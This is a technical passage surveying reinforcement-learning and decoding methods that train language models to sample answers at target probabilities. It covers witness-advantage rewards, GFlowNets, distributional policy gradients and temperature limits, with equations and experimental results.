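Arabi and colleagues derive a reward for each response from the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). MMD compares the average value of a test function under two distributions and takes the largest difference that any function in a chosen set can produce. The function that produces it, the *witness function*, shows where the distributions differ. For a finite list of outcomes, with any two outcomes treated as either identical or completely different, the squared MMD between the model's distribution $\pi$ and the target $q$ is

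$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\pi,q) = \sum_x (\pi(x)-q(x))^2$$

The witness function is then proportional to $\pi(x)-q(x)$, which is positive for outcomes the model gives too often. To reduce the squared MMD, training should follow its negative gradient:

$$-\nabla\,\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \sum_x 2\,(q(x)-\pi(x))\,\nabla\pi(x) = \sum_x \pi(x)\cdot 2\,(q(x)-\pi(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(x)$$

The last expression is an average over the model's own draws, which is what a policy-gradient method estimates. The correct reward for outcome $x$ is therefore $2(q(x)-\pi(x))$. The model's probability $\pi(x)$ is unknown, so Arabi and colleagues estimate it from the other draws in the group. This gives the *witness advantage* of draw $i$ with outcome $x_i$:

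$$A_i = 2\,\bigl(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other $G-1$ draws that have the same outcome. In the group with eight heads and two tails, seven of the nine other flips match each heads, and one of the nine matches each tails:

| Outcome | Share among the other flips | Witness advantage | After subtracting the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 7/9 | −0.56 | −0.27 |
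| Tails | 1/9 | +0.78 | +1.07 |

Arabi and colleagues leave out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation because dividing removes information about the size of the error. In this group, dividing would give advantages of −0.5 for heads and +2 for tails whether the target was a fair coin or a 70/30 coin. Without the division, the advantages for the 70/30 target are much smaller, at −0.11 and +0.43.

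Like inverse probability scaling, the witness advantage cannot bring back an outcome that the model has stopped sampling.

### Counting only the other draws

Counting a draw towards the frequency of its own outcome would penalise rare outcomes more than common ones. In the example, the frequency of tails would rise from 1/9 to 2/10 and that of heads from 7/9 to 8/10. The reward for tails would fall by 0.18 and the reward for heads by only 0.04, which favours the outcome that is already too common.

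Subtracting the group mean introduces a similar bias, even when each draw is left out of its own frequency. The mean depends on the draw being scored, because that draw affects the frequencies used for the others. Arabi and colleagues show that the average update becomes

$$-\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{MMD}^2 + \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla \sum_x \pi(x)^2$$

The second term raises the collision probability. If the model can represent any distribution, the term moves the optimum by at most $1/(G-2)$ in TV distance, or 0.016 for groups of 64. The optimum for a 70/30 coin becomes 70.3/29.7 with groups of 64 and 72.5/27.5 with groups of 10. The optimum for a fair coin does not move. Counting each draw in its own frequency would double the maximum shift.

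### Why the sign is not enough

A simpler reward is +1 for an outcome that is too rare among the other draws and −1 for one that is too common. This *sign witness* comes from TV distance the way the witness advantage comes from MMD, but it fails for rare outcomes.

Suppose the target for an outcome is once in 1,000 draws and the group size is 64. If none of the other 63 draws has that outcome, its frequency is zero and the reward is +1. If even one does, the frequency is at least 1/63, far above the target, and the reward is −1. The rewards would be the same if the target were once in 100 draws. The average reward stays positive until the model's probability of producing the outcome reaches about 1.1 percent, 11 times the 1-in-1,000 target.

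Arabi and colleagues saw this failure on Zipf distributions, which have a few common outcomes and a long tail of rare ones. After training, the median TV distance was 0.60 with the sign witness and 0.10 with the witness advantage. On the other training families, the two rewards performed about equally well, with medians of 0.15 and 0.13.

### Training a small model

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In five of six distribution families, the model correctly named the distribution and its parameters for at least 90 percent of the targets, but it could not sample from them. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. Training with the witness advantage lowered this to 4.1 percent, about eight times the target.

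The training set had 80 targets from five families: biased coins and the binomial, geometric, Poisson and Zipf distributions. Training took about one GPU-hour. The tests included new parameters for the same families and 100 targets from five new families, such as the highest roll of several dice. The prompts for the new families listed the valid outcomes.

The comparison below includes a model that Arabi and colleagues trained on the same targets with supervised cross-entropy loss. Errors are median excess TV, and the first two rows exclude the Zipf targets. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

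| | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy training gave the lower error on familiar families but damaged the model's other abilities. The damage may have come from the training setup rather than the supervised loss. The cross-entropy run used a learning rate five times as high and no KL penalty, and Arabi and colleagues did not tune it to preserve those abilities. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* used gentler training and found little damage of this kind.

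The improvement on new families was uneven. The error on the logarithmic series fell from 0.61 to 0.14, but the error on the number of empty boxes after balls land in boxes at random stayed at about 0.62. The logarithmic series resembles the geometric distributions in the training set, because both assign steadily falling probabilities to 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Arabi and colleagues trained one model on a single geometric target and another on 240 targets from 15 families. The median error on new families fell by 33 percent for both. But the single-target model did not follow the parameter in the prompt. It was accurate only for geometric distributions close to its training target, and it became worse on two of the new families. A lower median error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to follow stated odds in general. For a model trained on five families, with the valid outcomes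 listed in the training prompts, the median error fell by only 24 percent, but accuracy improved on all five new families.

Large errors also remained on some training targets. For the hardest Poisson targets, the average of the model's draws rose from a tenth of the correct value to about half of it.

The subgroup reward left the median TV on the training targets outside the Zipf family at its starting value of 0.55. On new parameters, the witness advantage beat the subgroup reward in all three training runs. On new families, the subgroup reward reduced the error by 25 to 31 percent, depending on the group size, and the witness advantage reduced it by 34 to 39 percent, but the confidence intervals overlapped at every size.

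None of the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged did as well on the new families. The best of them, which set a separate temperature for each target using the correct probabilities, reduced the error by 19 percent. Four larger untrained models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, had higher errors than the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model.

When Arabi and colleagues rewarded the model only for valid answers, plus an entropy bonus for variety, its error on the training targets rose from 0.477 to 0.663. Many targets, such as a coin that should almost always land tails, need less spread than the model already has.

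### Urns, opinions and sibling pairs

Arabi and colleagues also trained the model on two tasks with at most six possible answers. In one, the model was given a description of an urn of coloured balls and had to draw a ball. In the other, it was told how people in a country had answered a survey question and had to give one answer. They tested the model on new urns and questions, on the same kinds of prompts without the stated probabilities, and on the book preferences of demographic groups, a task it had not been trained on.

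In a separate experiment, the prompt named a parent and its children and asked for a random pair of siblings. In the uniform version, the model had to work out the possible pairs itself, of which there are 28 for eight children. In the other version, the prompt listed each pair with its probability.

| Task | Excess TV before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Urn draws | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Survey answers | 0.26 | 0.03 |
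| Urns and surveys without stated probabilities | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Book preferences | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Sibling pairs, equally likely | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Sibling pairs, unequal stated probabilities | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The urn and survey results are much better than those on the new mathematical families, perhaps because the urn and survey prompts gave the probability of every option, so the model did not have to calculate it. This training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points. The method can also help when the prompt does not list the possible answers. On the uniform sibling task, the share of valid pairs that appeared at least once in 500 draws rose from 71 to 93 percent.

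All of these runs trained the same small model, and training responses had at most 24 tokens, too few for much written reasoning. The method also needs a finite set of outcomes with known probabilities. For free text, Arabi and colleagues suggest measuring the similarity between responses instead of requiring an exact match, but they have not tested this.

### Rewards for uniform choice

An earlier method, *Group-Aware Policy Optimization* (GAPO), works only for uniform targets. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, gave a valid answer $x$ from a list of $L$ items the reward

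$$1 - \left(f(x) - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

where $f(x)$ is the answer's share of all the valid answers in the group. An invalid answer gets −1. With eight items, an answer that makes up half the valid answers gets 0.625, and one that makes up a sixteenth gets 1.0625.

GAPO includes each answer when calculating that answer's frequency, but this does not matter for a uniform target. If all the answers are valid, GAPO's rewards are proportional to the witness advantages after GRPO subtracts the group mean. The two methods differ when the target is uneven, which GAPO's formula does not handle.

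Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to pick items from lists of animals, foods, numbers and other things, then tested the models on ten lists from new categories, such as planets and musical instruments. The trained models' average Jensen–Shannon divergence from uniform was below 0.1, compared with more than 0.3 for the untrained models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

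The training also made answers to open-ended requests more varied. When Anschel and colleagues asked for one item from a category, such as a city, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 different answers in 500 calls, up from 24 before training. Its haikus, jokes and stories also became more varied, but the tests of these measured only variety, not quality.

After training, the model's score on about 200 school mathematics problems fell from 83.5 to 77.2 percent under strict answer-format rules but rose from 86.5 to 90.5 percent under looser ones. The training seems to have affected formatting rather than arithmetic.

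Anschel and colleagues also tried supervised training on the 7-billion-parameter model. The training made choices from lists somewhat more even, but it cut the number of different answers to open-ended requests from 29 to 3, whereas GAPO raised it to 112. Supervised training had the opposite effect on most of Baldelli and colleagues' models, so the drop is not a general weakness of the method.

The same idea can apply to properties of longer texts. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a reward whose target is for every genre, style and tone label to appear equally often in a group of stories. Another language model assigns the labels. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rewards responses for being both good and different in meaning from one another. This method has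 no target frequencies, so it cannot teach a model to give one answer 90 percent of the time.

### Other ways to measure the gap

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, extend GAPO to uneven targets by replacing $1/L$ with the target probability. They also derive rewards from three other measures of the gap between the group's frequencies $f$ and the target $q$. For eight heads and two tails from a fair coin, the rewards are:

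| Measure | Reward | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | $q - f$ | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Forward KL | $q/f - 1$ | −0.38 | +1.50 |
| Reverse KL | $\log(q/f)$ | −0.47 | +0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\log\frac{q+f}{2f}$ | −0.10 | +0.28 |

The squared-distance reward is the same as the witness advantage, except for a factor of two and whether each draw counts toward its own frequency. The forward-KL reward is inverse probability scaling with the target probability as the reward. It grows much faster than the squared-distance reward as an answer becomes rare, so it corrects the imbalance more strongly.

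Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to choose among five options, such as the five oceans. One target was uniform, and the other excluded two options and gave the other three equal probability. On new topics with the uniform target, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.047 after training with the forward-KL reward and 0.090 with the squared-distance reward, while a perfect sampler would score about 0.017. But the forward-KL reward led to more invalid answers, 1.9 percent compared with 0.7 percent.

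They then combined each frequency reward with a reward for correct answers. The model had to spread its solutions to mathematics problems over five human languages, or its solutions to programming problems over five programming languages. Rewarding correctness alone concentrated the solutions in Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, in Spanish on another, and in Python on the programming problems. All four frequency rewards kept the mathematics solutions close to the uniform target. For the target that excluded two languages, the reverse-KL reward was the most accurate and the squared-distance reward the least.

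This control reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training for correctness alone. Part of the drop may come from using languages in which the model is weaker. In some runs, the model also nearly stopped using a language that the target included.

These results do not show which reward is best for following stated odds. Within each run, every prompt had the same target, so the model did not have to adapt to new probabilities. Kulkarni and colleagues also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Arabi and colleagues removed.

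Small groups are a particular problem for rewards that contain a logarithm. Suppose an outcome has a target probability of 20 percent, the model gives it 1 percent of the time, and the group size is 16. The correct reverse-KL reward is $\log 20 = 3.0$. But if the outcome appears at all, its measured frequency is at least 1/16, so the reward cannot exceed $\log 3.2 = 1.2$.

In *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) prove that no estimate from a small group can completely remove the bias of a logarithmic reward, although a table of corrected values for each possible count can reduce it without extra computation during training. Rewards that are polynomials in the frequency do have unbiased estimates. The witness advantage is a simple example, because it is linear in the frequency and counts only the other draws.

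### When the target is a single observed number

In some prediction tasks, the training data has only one observed result for each input, such as a single measured running time for a program. Rewarding each prediction for its closeness to that number encourages the model to give the same prediction every time, even when the result is uncertain.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead score a group of $K$ predictions $p_1,\dots,p_K$ against the observed number $y$ with the *continuous ranked probability score*, written here so that higher is better:

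$$R = -\frac1K\sum_k |p_k-y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_k\sum_\ell |p_k-p_\ell|$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards spread. On average, the score is highest when the predictions follow the true distribution of results. Park and colleagues reward each prediction by how much the group's score would fall without it, rather than giving the whole group one reward.

In their example, the predictions are 3, 4 and 8, and the observed number is 5. The group scores −0.89. Without the 3 it would score −1.00, and without either the 4 or the 8 it would score −1.25. The 3 therefore receives 0.11, while the 4 and the 8 each receive 0.36. The 8 receives as much as the 4, despite being the furthest from 5, because it is the only prediction above 5.

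Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the speed and memory use of programs and the properties of molecules. They checked how often the observed value fell within the model's 90 percent prediction intervals, after adjusting the spread of every method's predictions in the same way. The gap from 90 percent, averaged over five datasets, was 3 percentage points with their reward, 15 with supervised fine-tuning and 42 with a reward based on squared error. This check measures whether the spread of predictions reflects real uncertainty, not whether a model can follow probabilities stated in a prompt.

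## Training towards a distribution defined by a reward

For a biography, a proof or a joke, nobody can list all the possible texts, let alone say how often each should appear. Scoring a finished text is often easy, though. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof, and a classifier can tell whether a biography is about a woman. A developer can turn such scores into a target distribution by giving every text $y$ a weight $P(y)$ of zero or more and defining

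$$p(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y P(y)$$

The weights are an *unnormalised* target, because they do not have to add up to 1.

### Why sampling is hard

The relative probability of two texts under this target is easy to compute because $Z$ cancels, but drawing a text is much harder. To sample each token with the correct probability, a language model would need the total weight of all the texts that could follow from each choice. Baldelli and colleagues could compute these totals for numbers because the possible answers form a small tree. Ordinary text has far more continuations to add up, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens.

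*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) gives the example of a five-sentence story with the fourth sentence missing. A pretrained model can compute the probability of the whole story with any candidate sentence in the gap, and this probability is a natural weight for that candidate. But a model that writes from left to right has to choose the fourth sentence before it reaches the fifth.

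One way to sample from an unnormalised target is to draw texts from the original model and discard those that fail a test. This is exact, but if one text in 10,000 passes, each accepted text takes about 10,000 attempts. Another way is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change to a text and uses the target's weights to decide whether to keep it. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) uses this method to generate text under soft constraints. In theory the samples eventually follow the target, but the process can be very slow, and it is hard to tell when it has run long enough. Training a model to follow the target moves most of this computation into training, and the model can then generate text in the usual way.

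### Constraints on averages

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, let the developer state how common a property should be, for example that half of all biographies should be about women. Many distributions satisfy such a requirement, including one that alternates between just two biographies. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,a)$ from the original model $a$. If $\phi_i(y)$ is 1 when text $y$ has property $i$ and 0 otherwise, that distribution is

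$$p(y) \propto a(y)\,e^{\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(y)}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a number that makes property $i$ more or less common.

Suppose the original model writes texts in category A 10 percent of the time, and the target is 50 percent. Multiplying the weight of every A text by 9 raises the category's total from 0.1 to 0.9, which equals the total for all other texts, so $\lambda = \log 9 \approx 2.2$. Dividing by $Z = 1.8$ then makes each A text five times as probable as before, and each other text five-ninths as probable. Two texts in the same category keep their relative probabilities.

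With several properties, changing one weight can shift the other averages. For example, if few scientists in the original model's biographies are women, making scientists more common makes women rarer. Khalifa and colleagues therefore draw a large sample from the original model and adjust all the $\lambda_i$ together until the weighted averages match the requirements. Requiring every text to have a property is the limiting case in which $\lambda_i$ grows without bound. The target is then the filtered model, which produces only texts with that property.

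The formula has the same form as the best policy under a KL-penalised reward. A reward of 1 for A texts, with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1/2.2 \approx 0.46$, would also give a 50/50 split, but to find that value a developer would need to know that the model originally produced A texts 10 percent of the time. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) therefore describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, which also covers targets that RLHF cannot express.

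### Fitting a model to the target

Khalifa and colleagues train a new model $\pi$ by minimising the forward KL divergence from $p$ to $\pi$. The gradient is an average over samples from $p$, which are not available, so their *distributional policy gradient* samples from another distribution $q$ and corrects for the difference:

$$-\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

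The computation can use $P$ in place of $p$, because $Z$ only changes the size of the step. At first, $q$ is the original model, so in the example above $P/q$ is 9 for A texts and 1 for all others. Training is therefore supervised fine-tuning on the original model's texts, with each A text counted nine times. The trained model replaces $q$ whenever it gets closer to the target than $q$ is. A better $q$ produces more of the rare texts and needs less extreme corrections.

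They tested this on a version of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, that had been trained to write biographies using examples from Wikipedia. One run set a target for the share of biographies about women, and another set targets for four professions at once.

| Biographies about | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Artists | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Scientists | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
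| Business people | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sportspeople | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

The shares all moved in the right direction, but the largest changes fell well short of their targets. Most of the shortfall probably comes from fitting the model, since Khalifa and colleagues had already adjusted the weights to satisfy the constraints closely. In a harder test, the target was for all biographies to be about scientists and half to be about women. After training, 75 percent were about scientists and 29 percent were about women.

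Another experiment shows the difference between matching a target and maximising it. The model had to produce only texts that a classifier would rate "very positive". When Khalifa and colleagues used $P(y)$ as an ordinary reward, all 10,000 samples from the trained model were the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism. An ordinary reward with a KL penalty did little better, with two sentences making up 80 percent of the samples.

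### Probability proportional to reward

Generative flow networks, or *GFlowNets*, are models trained to build an object step by step so that the probability of each finished object is proportional to its reward $R(y)$. Researchers first developed them to find varied candidates in scientific problems such as drug discovery. The target requires $Z\,\pi(y) = R(y)$ for every $y$, and one common loss, called *trajectory balance*, measures the violation directly:

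$$L(y) = \bigl(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\bigr)^2$$

Training adjusts $Z$ together with the model. Suppose heads and tails both have a reward of 1, so $Z = 2$, and the model gives heads 88 percent of the time. The expression inside the brackets is 0.57 for heads and −1.43 for tails, so training lowers the probability of heads and raises that of tails. Both values are zero when the model gives heads and tails equally often.

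Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with a related loss that compares stopping a text at different points and does not need a separate estimate of $Z$. The correct model has zero loss on any text, so training can include texts that the current model rarely writes. Hu and colleagues mixed the model's own samples with samples drawn at other temperatures and with stored texts from earlier in training. Training on this mixture can bring back an answer that the model has stopped giving, which inverse probability scaling and the witness advantage cannot do.

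In their first experiment, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer from 0 to 100. Their training method reduced the KL divergence from uniform from 3.37 to 0.0000975, about what would be expected from a perfect sampler over the 512,000 numbers they drew. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, taught the model to give valid numbers but left their distribution heavily skewed. The experiment covered a single prompt with a target distribution that is easy to write out, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning would have worked too.

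A second experiment used a target distribution that nobody could write out in full. The model had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that accepts only two at a time. The reward for a chain of steps was the joint probability that the original model assigned to the chain and the correct answer. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked examples, none with more than four numbers.

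| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72% | 20% | 13% |
| PPO | 31% | 14% | 6% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95% | 75% | 41% |

PPO found chains that earned high rewards but did not use the calculator properly. The GFlowNet's advantage depended on the worked examples. Without them, it performed poorly because it rarely generated a good chain. These scores measure accuracy, so they do not show whether the chains appeared in proportion to their rewards.

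### FlowRL and the effect of length

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2025) adapted trajectory balance to long written reasoning. Its target is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ with $\beta = 1/15$, and a small extra network estimates $\log Z$ from the prompt. In theory, ordinary reward training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ has the same target. On average, the loss also has the same gradient as the reverse KL that such training minimises.

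In practice, Zhu and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by the response's length $|y|$, because responses with thousands of tokens produced unstable updates. Setting the new loss to zero gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{|y|\,(r(y)/\beta - \log Z)}$$

A difference in reward now counts once for every token. For two responses of 400 tokens, a difference that should double the odds of one over the other would multiply them by $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$. Training stops long before it reaches such odds, but probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ no longer minimize the loss.

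In its own paper, FlowRL averaged 48.4 percent accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, gave FlowRL's solutions a diversity score almost twice PPO's. On one set of programming problems, FlowRL solved 37.4 percent at the first attempt and 56.3 percent within 16 attempts, while GRPO solved 32.8 and 52.3 percent. The extra attempts helped both methods by 19 to 20 points, so FlowRL's lead on these problems came from better single answers rather than more useful variety.

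Other researchers have not consistently reproduced FlowRL's advantage over GRPO. FlowRL was no better than GRPO on two of the three puzzle types in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both methods, and the average mathematics score was 40.2 percent with FlowRL and 42.5 percent with GRPO. The base models and training data differed from those in the FlowRL paper.

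### Keeping only the correct answers

If a program can check answers, the filtered model is a natural target. Its $Z$ is the base model's success rate. If the base model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, each correct answer should become four times as probable.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* trains towards this target with a family of divergences that has forward KL at one end ($\alpha = 0$) and reverse KL at the other ($\alpha = 1$). For values of $\alpha$ below 1, each sampled answer receives the reward

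$$\min\!\left(\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right)$$

The table shows how this reward treats correct answers that the model gives too rarely or too often.

| Answer | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 times too rare | 10 | 9 | 0.005 |
| Correct, at the target frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, 4 times too common | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |

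At a low $\alpha$, training strongly favours neglected correct answers. Near $\alpha = 1$, it treats all correct answers almost equally, so it behaves like ordinary reward training. Without the cap of 10, training with a low $\alpha$ is unstable.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The test measured the share of 200 theorems that the model proved on the first attempt (accuracy) and the share it proved at least once in 256 attempts (coverage).

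| Model | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% |

GRPO made the model more accurate but reduced its coverage by 11 theorems. With $\alpha = 0.96$, the model was almost as accurate as with GRPO and covered 10 more theorems. Coverage was highest at $\alpha = 0.25$, but it exceeded the starting model's by only four theorems and the penalised GRPO model's by three, which is weak evidence of an improvement over either.

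Coverage counts a theorem as solved after one successful proof, so it does not show whether the correct proofs kept their original proportions. The paper also does not settle why $\alpha$ matters, given that every divergence in the family has the same optimum if the network can represent the target. It suggests that the network may be unable to represent the target, or that different losses may lead training along different paths. It proposes raising $\alpha$ gradually during training to distinguish between these explanations.

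### Targets built from a group of samples

Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, avoids estimating $Z$ over all texts by defining a target only for the responses in one GRPO group. Each response's target share is $e^{r/\tau}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the group, where $\tau$ sets how strongly the shares favour high rewards. DMPO adds to the GRPO loss the average squared difference between these target shares and the model's own shares. The model's shares are computed from the average log-probability per token, which causes the same length problem as in FlowRL.

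DMPO was tested on hard optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The quality score compares each solution with a conventional algorithm's and is zero if the solution is invalid. DMPO averaged 43.9 percent on the text version, compared with 40.1 for GRPO, and 43.1 against 38.4 on a version with images. Allowing 16 attempts raised DMPO's quality score to 58.3 percent and GRPO's to 51.9, which suggests that DMPO found a wider range of good solutions. On mathematics, DMPO averaged 44.5 percent, 2 points above GRPO.

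The distribution-matching term was not enough by itself. Without the GRPO loss, the score on the image version was 38.5 percent, about the same as with GRPO. The target distribution also covers only outputs the model has just sampled, so if a group contains no valid solution, there is none to match.

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, deal with outcomes that almost never repeat exactly, such as images or points on a map. Inverse probability scaling has nothing to count in that case, so they count near neighbours instead. Each reward becomes

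$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{\rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \sum_j e^{-\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2/2h^2}$$

where $h$ sets how close two outcomes must be to count as similar. If three of four equally rewarded outcomes coincide and the fourth is far away, the three each keep a third of their reward and the fourth keeps all of it.

In a test with four equally rewarded regions on a square, ordinary GRPO always ended in one region. With the scaled rewards, GRPO ended in each region in 24 to 26 percent of attempts, while a GFlowNet's shares ranged from 19 to 32 percent. The GFlowNet matched the target better on a grid of small cells, with a TV distance of 0.15, compared with 0.22 for GRPO with scaled rewards.

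The result depends on $h$. If $h$ is very small, every outcome counts as unique and the rewards do not change. If $h$ is very large, all outcomes count as the same, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the scaling. For images or text, the choice of $h$ and of the distance measure therefore partly determines what the model spreads its probability over.

### Variety without a target

Some methods reward unusual answers without setting a target frequency for any answer. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how a developer picks preference pairs for DPO. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. The paper's method, DivPO, divides the pool into good and poor responses, then trains the model to prefer the rarest good response to the most common poor one. Rarity can be measured by a response's probability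 under the model, by how infrequent its words are, or by using another language model as a judge.

Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model named more than 10 percent of these people Astrid. All correctly formatted replies counted as equally good, so in most training pairs the preferred reply was rare and the rejected one was common. Training raised the share of distinct names, cities and occupations by up to 30 percent over the original model, and by up to 45.6 percent over a model trained with DPO, with similar or better quality scores.

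DivPO does not train a model to stop at a chosen frequency. If the starting model rarely answers "tails", tails is always preferred to heads in a fixed set of pairs, and the DPO loss keeps falling as tails becomes more likely, even past 50 percent. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran a version that makes new pairs during training, in which tails would stop being preferred once it became the more common answer. That could bring the answers for a fair coin to an even split, but it would also push those for a 70/30 coin towards one.

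### Whether a reward is a probability scale

Most rewards say which of two answers is better, and perhaps by how much. They do not say how often each should appear. Suppose a judge scores three jokes 8, 4 and 1 out of 10. Several simple rules turn these scores into different targets:

| Probability proportional to | Joke scored 8 | Joke scored 4 | Joke scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 62% | 31% | 8% |
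| Score + 10 | 42% | 33% | 26% |
| $e^{\text{score}}$ | 98% | 2% | 0.1% |
| $e^{\text{score}/4}$ | 65% | 24% | 11% |

If probability is proportional to the score, the distribution depends on where the scale puts zero. Making probability proportional to the exponential of the score removes that dependence, but the size of a point then matters, because doubling every score squares the odds between any two outputs. A judge's scale from 1 to 10 doesn't determine where zero should be or how much a point should count.

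The number of possible texts also matters. If one excellent text has a reward of 1 and 1,000 mediocre ones have a reward of 0.01 each, sampling in proportion to reward produces the excellent text only 9 percent of the time. Bad texts vastly outnumber good ones, which is a reason to multiply the reward by the original model's probability, as Khalifa and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues do. The target then gives more weight to texts that the original model was already likely to produce.

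The scale has a clear meaning when the weight is a probability. In the story with a missing sentence, one candidate should appear twice as often as another if it makes the whole story twice as probable. The resulting frequencies are only as accurate as the probabilities the model supplies, and Hu and colleagues say their method does not correct that model's miscalibration. Constraints on averages also avoid the problem of an unclear scale, because the developer states the frequencies and calculates the weights from them.

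Suppose the prompt is "Name a random city" and the reward is 1 for any real city. If the reward alone defined the target, a city the size of a village would be as likely as Tokyo. Multiplying the reward by the base model's probabilities would preserve that model's preference for famous places. A constraint could correct part of that preference without a complete list of cities. For example, if the base model named an African city 4 percent of the time and the developer wanted 20 percent, giving African cities a weight of 6 would be enough, and the odds of Cairo relative to Kigali would stay the same.

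## Decoding and prompting methods that leave the weights unchanged

People who use a model through an API usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt and sometimes the decoder settings. Decoder settings help only if the model's scores are already roughly right. A prompt can do more because it can bring in randomness from another source, such as a supplied random number or a long string of characters.

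### What temperature can repair

A decoder at temperature $T$ divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax. If the logit of A is $d$ higher than the logit of B, the odds become

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = e^{d/T}$$

Raising the temperature makes the odds more even but never reverses them. Arabi and colleagues' small model, for example, gave heads 67.8 percent of the time for a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time. A higher temperature could bring that figure down towards 50 percent, but not below it.

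For a 70/30 choice, $d/T$ must equal $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, so a gap of 14 requires a temperature of about 16.5. The gap of 14.75 that Jang and colleagues measured in GPT-4o requires a temperature of 17.4. The API allows at most 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,600 to 1.

Removing the API's limit would cause another problem. Suppose 100,000 other tokens have logits 30 below A's. At a temperature of 1, their combined chance of being drawn is about one in 100 million. At 17.4, together they are almost 18,000 times as likely as A, so the model would nearly always write nonsense.

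Restricting the decoder to A and B avoids the nonsense, but the right temperature still differs between prompts. When GPT-4o chose among three options at 50, 30 and 20 percent, the log-probability gap between the top two was 3.75, so matching their 50:30 ratio requires a temperature of 7.3. For an even choice between 1 and 5, the gap was 9.21, and no finite temperature makes the two equally likely. A developer who knows the correct odds and can calculate a temperature for each prompt could instead draw the answer with a random number generator.

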